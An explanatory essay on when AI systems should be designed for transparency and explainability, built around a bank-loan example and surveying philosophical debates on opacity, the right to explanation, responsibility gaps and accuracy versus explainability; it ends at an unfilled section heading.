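# When AI systems should be designed to serve an ethical principle such as transparency

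## What does it mean to build an AI system to serve an ethical principle?

Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems want them to perform a task well, usually want them to earn or save money, and may also want them to follow a moral principle such as transparency or accountability. Designing a system to serve an ethical principle means letting that principle influence the choice of model, the data, the interface and the office procedures around the software, even where another choice would be cheaper or more accurate.

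Lending is a simple example. When a woman applies to a bank for a loan, the bank's software uses her details and the records of earlier borrowers to estimate how likely she is to default. The bank turns her down, and she asks why. The bank's functional goal is to tell reliable borrowers from unreliable ones with as few errors as possible. Its economic goal is to lose less money on bad loans and spend less on staff. If it also wants to give her the real reasons for the refusal, because the decision affects her life and may rest on a mistake, it has an ethical goal. These goals are often compatible, since an engineer who can see why the software rejected someone can also find faults in the data. But the bank must choose which goal to put first when nobody can explain the most accurate model, or when reasons detailed enough to help her would also help applicants who mean to cheat.

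Transparency has long been the most common ethical principle in AI guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies, 88% of them released after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and responsibility, including accountability, in 60. No principle appeared in all 84. The guidelines mostly presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but some gave legal reasons or aimed to build trust, and a few linked it to democracy. They also differed on what an organisation should disclose: its source code, its use of data, the limits of the system, or who is responsible for it. The figure of 73 therefore overstates the agreement, especially since Jobin and colleagues counted explainability, interpretability and disclosure as forms of transparency.

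### Opacity, transparency and the terms around them

A system is opaque if the people concerned cannot follow the reasons for its output, even if they can read its code. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge describes a machine learning model as a function, M_θ(x) = ŷ. For the bank, x would be the facts about the applicant, ŷ the estimated risk, and θ the numbers that training adjusts until the estimates are good. Unless the owner keeps the code secret, a person with enough time can usually look up the form of the function. But θ may contain millions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal why this applicant received this estimate.

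Boge uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if, at that time, the person does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. So the bank's system may be opaque to the applicant and much less opaque to the engineer who built it. Secrecy can make a system opaque, as complexity can, because even a very simple rule is opaque to an applicant who never sees it.

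Transparency is the availability of information about a system (its purpose, data, rules, performance and use) to people with a reason to have it. The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), has a similar definition, which requires that stakeholders receive the relevant information. Explainability is the ability of a system, or of a method applied to it, to show a given person why the system produces its outputs. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that an organisation can be transparent by releasing information as it stands, but an explanation usually requires someone to make that information intelligible. If the bank published its code and training data, the applicant would still not know why it refused her. The paper also separates global explanations of how a system works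 as a whole from local explanations of a single decision, which are the kind the applicant needs.

Interpretability is the least settled of these words. Beaudouin and colleagues use it as a synonym for explainability. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the degree to which someone gains, and can use, the information that the system offers, so it depends on the person as well as the system. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is now under revision, transparency answers "what happened", explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why". "Interpretable model" has a narrower meaning, discussed below.

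Traceability is the ability to find out where an output came from, such as which data and model version contributed to it. It generally requires logs, and auditors depend on it. Accountability means that identifiable people must answer for a decision and correct mistakes. NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency. But transparency does not guarantee accountability, since a bank could disclose everything about its system and still leave a wrongly refused applicant with nobody to complain to.

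Authors disagree about how transparency, explainability and accountability relate to one another. Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability as part of transparency, and transparency as one contribution to accountability, which they consider the overall ethical objective. They note that Waltl and Vogl make transparency part of explainability, and that the European Commission places explainability, traceability and communication under transparency. They think these differences matter only as a sign that there is no consensus, but the differences may matter more to anyone who has to buy or regulate a system. A supplier who promises "transparency" could satisfy one of these schemes by describing the training data, while the buyer expected reasons for each decision.

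Designers can make a system explainable in two broad ways. They can choose an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation, such as a short table of points for income, debts and missed payments. Or they can keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, such as how much the applicant's existing debts raised her estimated risk. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output, for instance that the bank would have approved the loan if she had owed 2,000 euros less.

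### When does a system embody a value?

Suppose the bank announces that its system is transparent. Philosophers of technology disagree about what would make that statement true, and some deny that a tool can carry a value at all. Their view is called the neutrality thesis. As *Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) explains it, technical objects are neutral means and only their users' conduct is good or bad, as in the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." Tollon finds the thesis inadequate because technology changes what people do and what they come to value. For example, the microwave oven made it much more convenient to eat alone.

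Ibo van de Poel has developed an influential alternative, first with Peter Kroes in 2014 for technical objects in general and then in 2020 for AI. On this view, a system embodies a value if its designers intended it to serve that value and its design makes it do so when properly used. A sea dyke embodies safety because engineers design dykes to protect people from floods, and dykes do protect them. A kitchen knife may contribute to someone's health by cutting vegetables, but it does not embody health because its makers did not design it for that purpose.

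The account separates the value that designers intend, the value that the system embodies, and the value that people realise when they use it. All of these can come apart at the bank:

- The designers want applicants to learn the true reasons for a refusal, and they attach a post-hoc explanation to every letter, but the method they chose picks out the wrong factors. They intended transparency and the system does not embody it. Only a redesign will help.
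- The explanations are accurate, but busy staff leave the page out of the envelope. The system embodies transparency and the bank fails to realise it. The remedy lies in training and office procedure, and the software can stay as it is.
- The bank picks a ten-line table of points because it is cheap to run, and applicants discover that they can follow it. The bank realises some transparency that nobody intended and that, on van de Poel's account, the system does not embody. Nothing protects it either, since the bank may switch to an opaque model next year without noticing that anything has gone.

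In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) argue against describing values as embedded or embodied in AI systems. They argue that values are what people regard as important, and that people keep reinterpreting them. For example, respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when it came to include informed consent to experiments. On their view, technology and society produce each other, and people attribute values to a system because of its effects on things they care about.

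Johnson and Verdicchio take one example from Lambrecht and Tucker's study of an advertisement on a social network for jobs in science and engineering. Its wording was explicitly gender-neutral. The network auctioned its advertising space, and companies selling consumer products were bidding heavily to reach younger women. This made it more expensive to show an advertisement to women, so fewer women than men saw the job advertisement. The economic goals of other advertisers were enough to defeat an ethical intention, without anyone having to write a preference for men into the code. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that better code alone would not solve problems of this kind.

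Johnson and Verdicchio also complain that van de Poel leaves it unclear whether values are in the code or in the wider arrangement of software, people and rules. The complaint is only partly fair, since van de Poel does count people and rules as components of an AI system, and could also trace the skewed result to the auction. They disagree more sharply over the Iron Dome, Israel's automated missile defence, which its designers meant to protect Israeli lives. If attackers find a tactic that gets through, the code has not changed, and Johnson and Verdicchio ask what has happened to the value supposedly in it. A defender of van de Poel can reply that the system still embodies the value but its users temporarily fail to realise it. That reply gets weaker the longer the new tactic lasts, because at some point the tactic becomes part of the normal conditions of use.

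Another objection is that van de Poel gives too much weight to intentions. Tollon, following Michael Klenk, argues that outsiders can rarely be sure what designers intended, and that two engineers might build physically identical objects with different aims. Original intentions also don't easily explain how an object's value can change when people put it to new uses. Klenk proposes looking at affordances, the actions that an object makes possible or more likely for the people around it. A chair, for example, affords sitting. Tollon adds that affordances differ in strength. A bank that prints its reasons in the refusal letter and a bank that supplies them on written request both let applicants find out why they were refused, but the first affords this far more strongly.

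The affordance account appeals to auditors because they can test what applicants manage to find out, whereas they have to reconstruct intentions from documents. The intention condition is still useful for the bank's own planning, since it distinguishes transparency the bank has committed to from transparency that arises by luck. Under all of these accounts, the bank needs more than good intentions to call its system transparent. How designers turn a value into a testable specification is a separate, more technical question.

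### Who wants an explanation?

Explainability always concerns a given person, so a designer needs to know who will be asking for an explanation. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles around a machine learning system and apply them to a loan application. The table adapts their analysis to the bank, with more familiar names for some roles.

| Role | At the bank | What they want from an explanation |
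|---|---|---|
| Developer | The bank's engineers or an outside supplier | To understand the system well enough to improve it |
| Operator | Staff who deal with customers and enter their details | To enter the right data and answer questions about the result |
| Decision-maker | Senior staff who set the rule for acting on the estimate | To make good decisions |
| Decision subject | The applicant | To know why, and to challenge or change the outcome |
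| Data subject | Earlier borrowers whose records trained the model | To know how their data affects decisions about others |
| Auditor | A financial regulator or ombudsman | To check compliance or investigate a complaint |

Operators and decision-makers need what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The decision subject needs contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. An explanation that supports one of these may do little for the other. Tomsett and colleagues observe that people's interests may even conflict: the applicant would like to know how to lower her risk score, but the lender may fear that she will game the system if she knows too well how it works.

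The roles can overlap. A driver who plans a route on a phone is at once the operator, the decision-maker and the decision subject. In medicine the roles are open to dispute, and Tomsett and colleagues report that they debated among themselves whether the doctor or the patient makes the decision. A person's role also doesn't determine how much they understand, since a loan applicant may be a statistician. For this reason, *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) replaces categories based on role and expertise with a framework that describes what people know separately from what they need to have explained.

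The right amount of detail also varies. Beaudouin and colleagues imagine a partly self-driving car that fails to slow for a cyclist. Investigators would want a record of everything that led to the failure. The driver only needs to know, in time, that the car has not recognised the cyclist and that she must brake. The full record would overwhelm her.

### What is the explanation ultimately for?

We can know who wants an explanation without knowing why it is worth having. Boge distinguishes the proximate aim of an explanation method, which is to help someone understand some aspect of a model, from its ultimate aim, which is whatever that understanding is supposed to achieve. The ultimate aim may have nothing to do with explanation.

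In one example, members of a conference audience imagined that they had cancer and chose between a human surgeon, with a 15% risk of death, and a robot, with a 2% risk. Nobody knew how the robot worked, and it would not answer questions. All but one person chose the human. The proximate aim of an explanation would be to show how the robot works, but Boge identifies the ultimate aim as getting patients to consent to the most reliable treatment, or simply saving lives. The poll is weak evidence about real patients, because the audience only imagined being ill. It does show how the two aims can differ, because an explanation could reassure people without being accurate, even if the robot were unreliable.

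The other example, which Boge borrows from Baum and colleagues, concerns a job applicant called April. A fully automated hiring system ranks her last, perhaps because she is a Black woman, and it seems that nobody can be held responsible for excluding her. If an explanation method had shown someone in the personnel department which factors led to the ranking, that person could have borne responsibility for acting on it. The proximate aim is again to make the reasons visible, but explainability here ultimately serves accountability by helping to locate responsibility.

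Boge concludes from these cases that the ultimate aim depends on the setting in which people use a system, not on the individual stakeholder, and that in science this aim is to understand the phenomena under study. The loan case fits this conclusion less well. The applicant, the lender and the regulator share one setting, but the applicant wants an explanation to get a fair hearing, the lender to lend profitably, and the regulator to ensure compliance with the law. A designer who decides only on the proximate aim of making the model understandable has not yet chosen among these ultimate aims.

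## Why would transparency be worth designing for?

The applicant, the bank and the regulator want explanations for different purposes, and philosophers disagree about which of these purposes gives the bank a moral reason to explain its decision. This disagreement matters for design because some arguments support telling the applicant which facts counted against her, while others support publishing the lending rules or giving reasons to the employee who signs the refusal.

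The bank may have a moral reason to explain a decision even if nobody has a right to the explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) sets three conditions for such a right. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden. Whether European law already contains such a right is a separate, legal dispute.

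We can test the arguments on a case where an explanation would change nothing. Suppose the bank was correct to refuse the loan, the applicant could not have qualified and cannot qualify now, and nobody will act differently after learning why she was refused. If an argument still gives the bank a reason to explain, it implies that the explanation matters for more than its effects.

### Transparency as a means to other values

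Most arguments for transparency do treat it as a tool. In 2009 Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi argued that information transparency is not an ethical principle in itself but a "pro-ethical" condition, which can enable or impair other principles. Accountability and informed consent, for instance, depend on people having information, while privacy limits what an organisation may disclose. The instrumental argument runs roughly as follows:

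1. An organisation should respect values such as fairness, autonomy and accountability when it makes decisions about people.
2. Nobody can check or correct a system's effect on these values without relevant information about it.
3. Transparency makes that information available.
4. So an organisation that uses such a system has a reason to make it transparent.

*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) builds this dependence on a purpose into its definition. The paper calls something transparent to an audience when relevant and understandable information about it is available, accessible and sufficient for that audience's purpose. The transparency is moral when the purpose is to give an account of how the thing, which may be an algorithm or the organisation around it, supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals. Staff who know a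 system's limits are less likely to let it determine their judgement, and people who know what data trained it may be able to spot a bias. One of the paper's examples is an experimental Amazon tool for scoring job applications, which favoured men because most of the past applications in its training data came from men. An outsider who knew this about the data could have suspected the problem without understanding the tool's calculations.

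The weak point is premise 2, which is plausible for information in general but much less so for explanations. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses the philosopher Maya Krishnan's view that the distribution of a system's outcomes is enough to identify bias. If that is right, a regulator could check the bank for fairness with a table of approvals and refusals by group. Publishing the table would be a form of transparency, but the model could stay opaque. The argument also gives the bank no reason to explain a decision when the explanation changes nothing.

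Hayes (2020) gives transparency a firmer basis in *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations*, deriving a duty of transparency from other duties, including beneficence and justice, and grounding it in the value of knowledge, which is good in itself. The duty is "overridable but ineradicable". The police may have good reason to keep part of a crime-prediction system secret, but the reason for disclosure still counts, and theirs must outweigh it. Because this view appeals to knowledge for its own sake, it supports transparency even in the case in which nothing changes, but it gives only weak support. Knowing how many lines of code the bank's software contains would be good in the same way, and the general value of knowledge doesn't show why the bank owes this particular information to this applicant.

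### Is an explanation worth having for its own sake?

Vredenburgh, in *Freedom at Work* (2022), offers a more specific account of what people lose. She imagines an unjust society with trustworthy, all-knowing oracles, who predict that it will be just within five years. Five years later it is. A central algorithmic system now allocates benefits and burdens and administers the laws, and it is too complex for anyone but the oracles to understand. The citizens know that their society is just but not why. Vredenburgh expects many readers to feel that something is still wrong, and explains the feeling with an argument that draws on Hegel:

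1. People cannot help taking some attitude towards the institutions that shape their lives, from endorsement to opposition.
2. It is valuable in itself for this attitude to fit what the institutions are really like, and to rest on reasons that the person can grasp.
3. It can rest on such reasons only if the person understands what makes the institutions good or bad.
4. So an explanation of what makes them good or bad, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, is valuable in itself.

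The explanation is valuable here because understanding it is part of having the right attitude, much as it is better to know that a friend is false than to stay pleasantly deceived. People whose circumstances systematically prevent this understanding are alienated, even if their institutions are just. Vredenburgh is mainly concerned with work. Ayesha, a gig worker in Hyderabad, is paid per judgement to compare photographs of Uber drivers when software flags a mismatch. Platforms divide such work into pieces so small that workers may not know what product they are contributing to, and usually give them no way to talk to one another.

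This argument passes the test better than the instrumental one, though part of its support does not. Vredenburgh also argues that social roles leave much unspecified, so a teacher needs to understand the school system to decide how to be a good teacher in it, but this point concerns what the teacher goes on to do. If nobody will act differently, the argument rests on the claim that it is better to endorse an institution for reasons one understands than on an oracle's word. People who are content to trust the oracle may not accept this claim, and Vredenburgh offers no further premise that would commit them to it.

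The argument also gives designers less to do than one might expect. Vredenburgh thinks that the complexity of algorithms is not the main threat to this kind of understanding, because people can often judge an institution by its purpose. If nobody's freedom should depend on having money for bail, a defendant can judge the bail system without knowing how an algorithm set the amount. Sometimes people do need to know an institution's general rules. When Indiana automated its welfare system, the number of denied applications doubled to more than a million in three years. The system labelled any error in the paperwork a "failure to cooperate". People can learn that rule without reading the code, and knowing it helps them see that the system worked to police and punish poor residents.

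Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, argues that explanations are intrinsically valuable because unexplainable systems can be dehumanising. Colaner gives three independent arguments for this, from participation, knowledge and actualisation. One could develop the argument from participation by saying that a bank treats an applicant as an object to be sorted if it gives her no reasons she could accept or dispute, and that this is wrong even if she has nothing to dispute. The arguments from knowledge and actualisation might be that people lose something when they cannot understand what governs them, or cannot exercise their capacity to reason about it. But a clerk who refuses to listen can dehumanise an applicant while giving her a perfect explanation, so explanations are at most one part of respectful treatment.

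### Self-advocacy, autonomy and power

The case for a right starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose protagonist, Josef K., never learns what crime he is accused of or how the court works. He has no say in the rules, cannot adapt his conduct to them, and cannot contest a mistake. Vredenburgh calls the cluster of abilities he lacks informed self-advocacy. It includes representing one's interests when others make the rules, forward-looking agency (working within the rules to reach one's goals) and backward-looking accountability (getting mistakes and unfairness put right). The argument is:

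1. Institutions that hold power over people who cannot realistically avoid them are legitimate and fair only if those people can engage in informed self-advocacy.
2. Opaque rules and opaque algorithms threaten this ability.
3. Explanations protect it better than other information does.
4. Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

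Forward-looking agency mainly requires causal explanations, from which people can learn what they would have to do to get the outcome they want. Backward-looking accountability requires normative explanations, which give the rule and the main reasons why it was right to apply it.

To defend premise 3, Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer turned him down, though he was qualified. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that such a piece of evidence would not be enough for most people in Behm's position, who have no lawyer for a father and would not have seen what it meant. A woman who learns that her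 credit score cost her a job is unlikely to know that the employer used it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. To contest the decision, she needs to know why the employer considered the score relevant.

Premise 4 faces a dilemma. Explanations simple enough to follow may be too crude to use, and explanations tailored to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts, such as caseworkers, who can interpret the rules and notice patterns across many cases. For example, the Australian government used an algorithm that assumed welfare claimants earned their income evenly through the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own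 cases. Vredenburgh accepts that some processes cannot be described even in general terms. If such a process distributes serious harms or things to which people are entitled, and people cannot learn how to comply, the right prohibits its use. She also accepts that an explanation is of little use to someone who has no way to appeal.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, deny that self-advocacy can support a general right to an explanation. To serve self-advocacy, an explanation must be true and open to independent checking. They argue that these requirements conflict with accurate decision-making in open-ended decisions, where people discover the right criteria as they go. A committee choosing someone for an entirely new post may learn what it values only by comparing the candidates, and might choose worse if it had to commit to checkable reasons beforehand. Cordasco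 and Véliz conclude that where people are owed a detailed explanation, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust. Their objection has less force against the bank, which knows in advance that it wants borrowers who repay. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, there is no such right.

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that an opaque system can undermine people's autonomy even if it is reliable and fair. On Vaassen's account, autonomy includes shaping one's life through deliberate plans, and people cannot plan for a life-changing decision without knowing what affects it. To isolate the effect of opacity, Vaassen imagines a system called GOV-1 that uses a questionnaire to choose among all applicants for government jobs. No team of people or machines would choose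 better candidates. The system is fair, the public trusts it, the government answers for its mistakes, and applicants can ask for reconsideration by other means. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers, so a student who wants to work for the government cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or a foreign exchange, or how much of the rest of life to give up for either.

The case is persuasive because reconsideration and accountability come too late to help the student plan. It also shows that the argument depends on people being able to act on an explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, notes that a person whose insurer rejects a claim over an existing illness still gains some control from knowing the reason, because she can try another insurer or vote for a different health system. If she could do neither, the argument would give the insurer no reason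 to tell her.

Vaassen and Vredenburgh both want people to be able to plan, but they disagree about what the bank should tell them. Vaassen thinks people need to know the robust patterns that connect a system's inputs with its outputs, for example that it nearly always refuses applicants above a certain level of debt. Vredenburgh would have the bank explain its general rules and what tends to cause people to repay their loans. This explanation discourages gaming, because applicants who act on it become better borrowers instead of merely looking like them. But if the model relies on something that has no causal connection with repayment, an applicant could follow the advice and still be refused. Under Vaassen's proposal, applicants would be warned of this because the bank would tell them how that factor affects its decisions.

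Seth Lazar's argument, as summarised by his research group MINT, is that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if need be, and that opaque computational systems may make this impossible. Taylor's more exact requirement is that those who authorise a power must be able to determine that its holders are using it legitimately and with proper authority. If a government cannot meet this condition without explaining its systems, it has a duty to explain them to the public, not only to the person refused. The duty holds even when the government has made every decision correctly and no citizen would object, because citizens must still be able to find out whether it is using its power properly. The argument is most convincing for policing, welfare and other state functions. A small lender with many competitors hardly governs anyone, though a credit-scoring company on which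 every bank relies might.

### Does opacity leave nobody answerable?

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) compares the automated system's rejection of April, the job applicant, with a case in which Herbert, the personnel manager, rejects her because she is a Black woman. People could rightly blame Herbert, but there may be no one to blame for the system's decision, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap. The paper gives two reasons for closing it. A manager who can be blamed has an incentive to take care. And April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, suffered from something that people built and chose to use, so she should be able to demand that someone admit the wrong and make amends.

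It may seem obvious that the blame lies with whoever built or bought the system. But many people contribute to such a system, and it may be that none of them could have foreseen that it would fail on an unusual combination of facts about one candidate. They may even have built the least biased system possible. Baum and colleagues therefore favour leaving the final decision to a person, and argue that this person needs an explanation:

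1. In high-stakes decisions, it should be possible to hold someone morally responsible.
2. Often only a person who makes the final decision can bear that responsibility.
3. People are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the relevant description.
4. Without an explanation of the system's recommendation, the decision-maker is often not in that position.
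5. So the decision-maker needs an explanation.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Suppose Herbert accepts the recommendation of an accredited system he has good reason to consider unbiased. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he cannot know that he is discriminating against her. If an explanation showed him that her college, hobbies and postcode had determined her ranking, he might notice that the college is historically Black and begin to doubt the ranking.

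Baum and colleagues also consider a case in which Herbert would put April in his top three and the system would not. The system may be biased, or it may have found that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he does is arbitrary. They conclude that a recommendation without an explanation is pointless when it agrees with the decision-maker and undermines responsibility when it disagrees. This conclusion is too strong, because agreement from an independent source can justify more confidence, and they concede that Herbert could sometimes rely on the system's track record or his own.

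Sceptics can object that the people who supply or use a system are nearly always responsible for it. Baum and colleagues answer that this fails when the harm was unforeseeable, and that if only the supplier is responsible, the companies using the system have little reason to be careful. Sceptics can also object that April needs someone to give reasons and express regret, not someone to blame. Baum and colleagues reply that a victim of discrimination should be able to resent a person who wronged her, but accept that this is debatable. They also leave open whether the law could make someone liable regardless of fault, because their argument concerns moral blame.

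That last concession matters for a bank or an employer that cares more about accountability than blame. It can appoint people to answer for its decisions whether or not anyone is blameworthy, so April can still have someone to turn to even if the system is opaque. But without some account of why the system ranked her last, that person will struggle to tell her what went wrong or prevent it from happening again. As for the test, an explanation could make a moral difference even if it didn't change Herbert's decision. He is responsible for discriminating against April if he rejects her after seeing that her race decided the ranking, but he may not be if he rejects her without knowing this.

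### Can automated systems supply what these arguments require?

Taylor accepts that explanations would help people to judge fairness, protect their autonomy and detect wider social harm, but doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations needed.

- To explain a decision, someone has to identify the factors that made a difference to it, and it is not clear that anyone can reliably do this for complex systems.
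- The arguments often call for reasons. If a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has little loan history, she may want to know whether loan history matters as a sign of responsible borrowing or only because it goes with being rich. A machine has no reasons or motives, and Taylor compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained.
- Explanations with enough detail would expose institutions to far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to bank managers. The case for a right would have to be strong enough to justify that burden.

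Taylor proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. On this view, a system that consistently favours the rich can be condemned for that alone, whatever produced the pattern. Taylor models this on the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which looks at the hostility women face rather than at what misogynists think. The proposal allows criticism of opaque systems, so it differs from the claim that an accurate system needs no explanation.

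One reply to the problem of reasons is that the bank can supply them. Somebody decided to include loan history or to keep a model that relies on it, and Vredenburgh's normative explanations state what justifies a rule, so the model itself does not need a motive. Taylor anticipates this reply and answers that companies usually hide their reasons too. But a company can stop hiding them, and Taylor agrees that people could then reasonably ask for them. So this part of the objection shows that some explanations are withheld, not that they are impossible. The objection is stronger when a model has found a pattern that nobody chose or can justify. The bank's honest answer would then be that its only reason for using the factor is that it predicts well, and the applicant could dispute whether that is good enough.

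Others argue that machines do have reasons of a kind. Baum and colleagues count as a system's reason any information that plays the right role in producing its recommendation, whether or not the system is aware of it. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, a later paper by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends explaining outputs by a system's practical reasons, starting from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. Reasons in this thin sense would help Herbert compare the system's grounds with his own. They would not show the mortgage applicant whether the bank was justified in caring about loan history, which is what Taylor's example calls for.

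On the problem of identifying the factors, Vaassen replies that the robust patterns people need for planning can be found by varying the inputs and recording the outputs, without examining the model's internals. Whether such methods give the right explanation is an empirical question, and Vaassen thinks it has to be investigated case by case. On the burden, Vredenburgh points to duties that institutions already have. American creditors, for instance, must give the principal reasons for every adverse decision.

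Information about outcomes also cannot do everything that explanations do. A table of refusals by income might show that the bank is unfair, but it would not help a particular applicant to qualify next year or help Herbert decide whether to trust a particular ranking. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve autonomy and the other goods. The two approaches can also work together. Vredenburgh notes that under American discrimination law, once suspicious statistical patterns are found, the employer must justify the practice behind them. Buijsman suggests another answer to the objection, which is that people must be able to explain only the final decision, and a person who reaches it on their own grounds can do so even if an opaque system supported them.

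### What to explain, and to whom

The arguments lead to different designs because they differ over both the content of an explanation and its audience.

| Argument | What the organisation should explain | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Means to other values (Hayes and colleagues) | Whatever bears on the value at stake, such as training data, limits or results | Anyone in a position to act on it |
| Alienation (Vredenburgh) | The system's purpose and function, and what makes them justified or not | Everyone who lives or works under it |
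| Forward-looking self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | The general rules and what tends to cause the desired outcome | People who may face a decision, with help from free experts |
| Backward-looking self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | The rule applied and the reasons for applying it | Decision subjects and their advocates |
| Autonomy (Vaassen) | Robust patterns linking inputs to outputs | Affected people, including future applicants |
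| Legitimacy (Lazar) | Who is using what power, and on what authority | The public that authorises it |
| Responsibility (Baum and colleagues) | The main reasons for a particular recommendation | The person making the final decision |
| Outcomes (Taylor) | The pattern of results across the population | Those who judge the system, such as regulators and the public |

People also need the information at different times. Future applicants need the rules and patterns before they apply, and the bank's employee needs the reasons for a recommendation before signing the refusal. A list of factors enclosed with the letter reaches the applicant in time for an appeal or another application, but too late to help the employee decide.

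## If a system is accurate, does it also need to be explainable?

Some philosophers think the bank doesn't need to explain its decisions if its system is accurate enough. They would say that an applicant who would repay her loan is better off with an opaque system that rarely misjudges people like her than with an understandable one that misjudges them more often. The argument is most persuasive in medicine, where mistakes can kill people.

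### The case for accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors often use treatments successfully without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises patients' moods. Relying on theories has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, testing whether a system works matters more than explaining how. He argues that regulators should approve a system only for the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve drugs for particular illnesses. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models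 "a lethal prejudice" because less accurate systems lead to missed diagnoses and needless tests.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects to comparing a diagnostic system with a treatment such as aspirin, because the system takes part in a decision, and doctors can usually explain their decisions. A doctor who doesn't know how lithium works can still say that she prescribed it because it helped similar patients in trials. This reply only partly succeeds. London also argues that much clinical judgement is opaque, because a doctor whose patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials relies on associations from experience that colleagues cannot inspect. And a doctor could justify following an accurate system the same way she justifies prescribing lithium, by pointing to its results.

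*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* offers a more practical response to the charge of lethal prejudice. Clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. This gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, because an accurate system doesn't help patients if clinicians don't use it.

London also reinterprets a case often used as a warning against opaque models. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than the general population. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. The researchers chose a less accurate model in which they could see and adjust the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network was right about who dies under current practice, and that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care. But the hospital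 still has to notice that these are different questions, and a test on records from the same hospitals would only confirm that the network was accurate.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the argument a general basis in 2021 with a view they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain the process. As Buijsman summarises the view, a doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system recommends. To count as reliable, a system must not only test well but also have been built and maintained in line with expert knowledge. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a technical test, but it would not be reliable in this sense, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality. So although computational reliabilism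 doesn't require explainability, it still requires a good deal of transparency, since someone has to know what data the system uses and how its makers tested it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools lead to a regress. If a tool produces a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an input that mattered most, the user needs some reason to believe that the heatmap describes the system correctly. That seems to require an explanation of the tool, and so on. Buijsman answers that most explanation tools are not themselves opaque, and that heatmaps and counterfactual explanations do describe part of a system's behaviour correctly. This answer is more convincing for counterfactuals, because there is a simple way to check them and none for heatmaps. If the bank's letter states that a debt 2,000 euros lower would have led to approval, anyone with access to the system can enter the lower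 debt and see whether the system approves the application.

Maya Krishnan's claim that outcomes are enough to identify bias is part of a wider argument. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan considers why people want to understand these systems and argues that each purpose can be achieved another way. For instance, a system's reliability can justify believing its output. When a person and a system disagree, Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which features the system considered. Many experiments have come close to testing this last claim, because they showed people such features.

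Scott Robbins objects that explanations are either useless or unnecessary. He argues that an explanation helps only someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that programmers could then write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to state rules for making it. For example, most of us can tell whether someone drives well, even though nobody could write down everything a good driver does.

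### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

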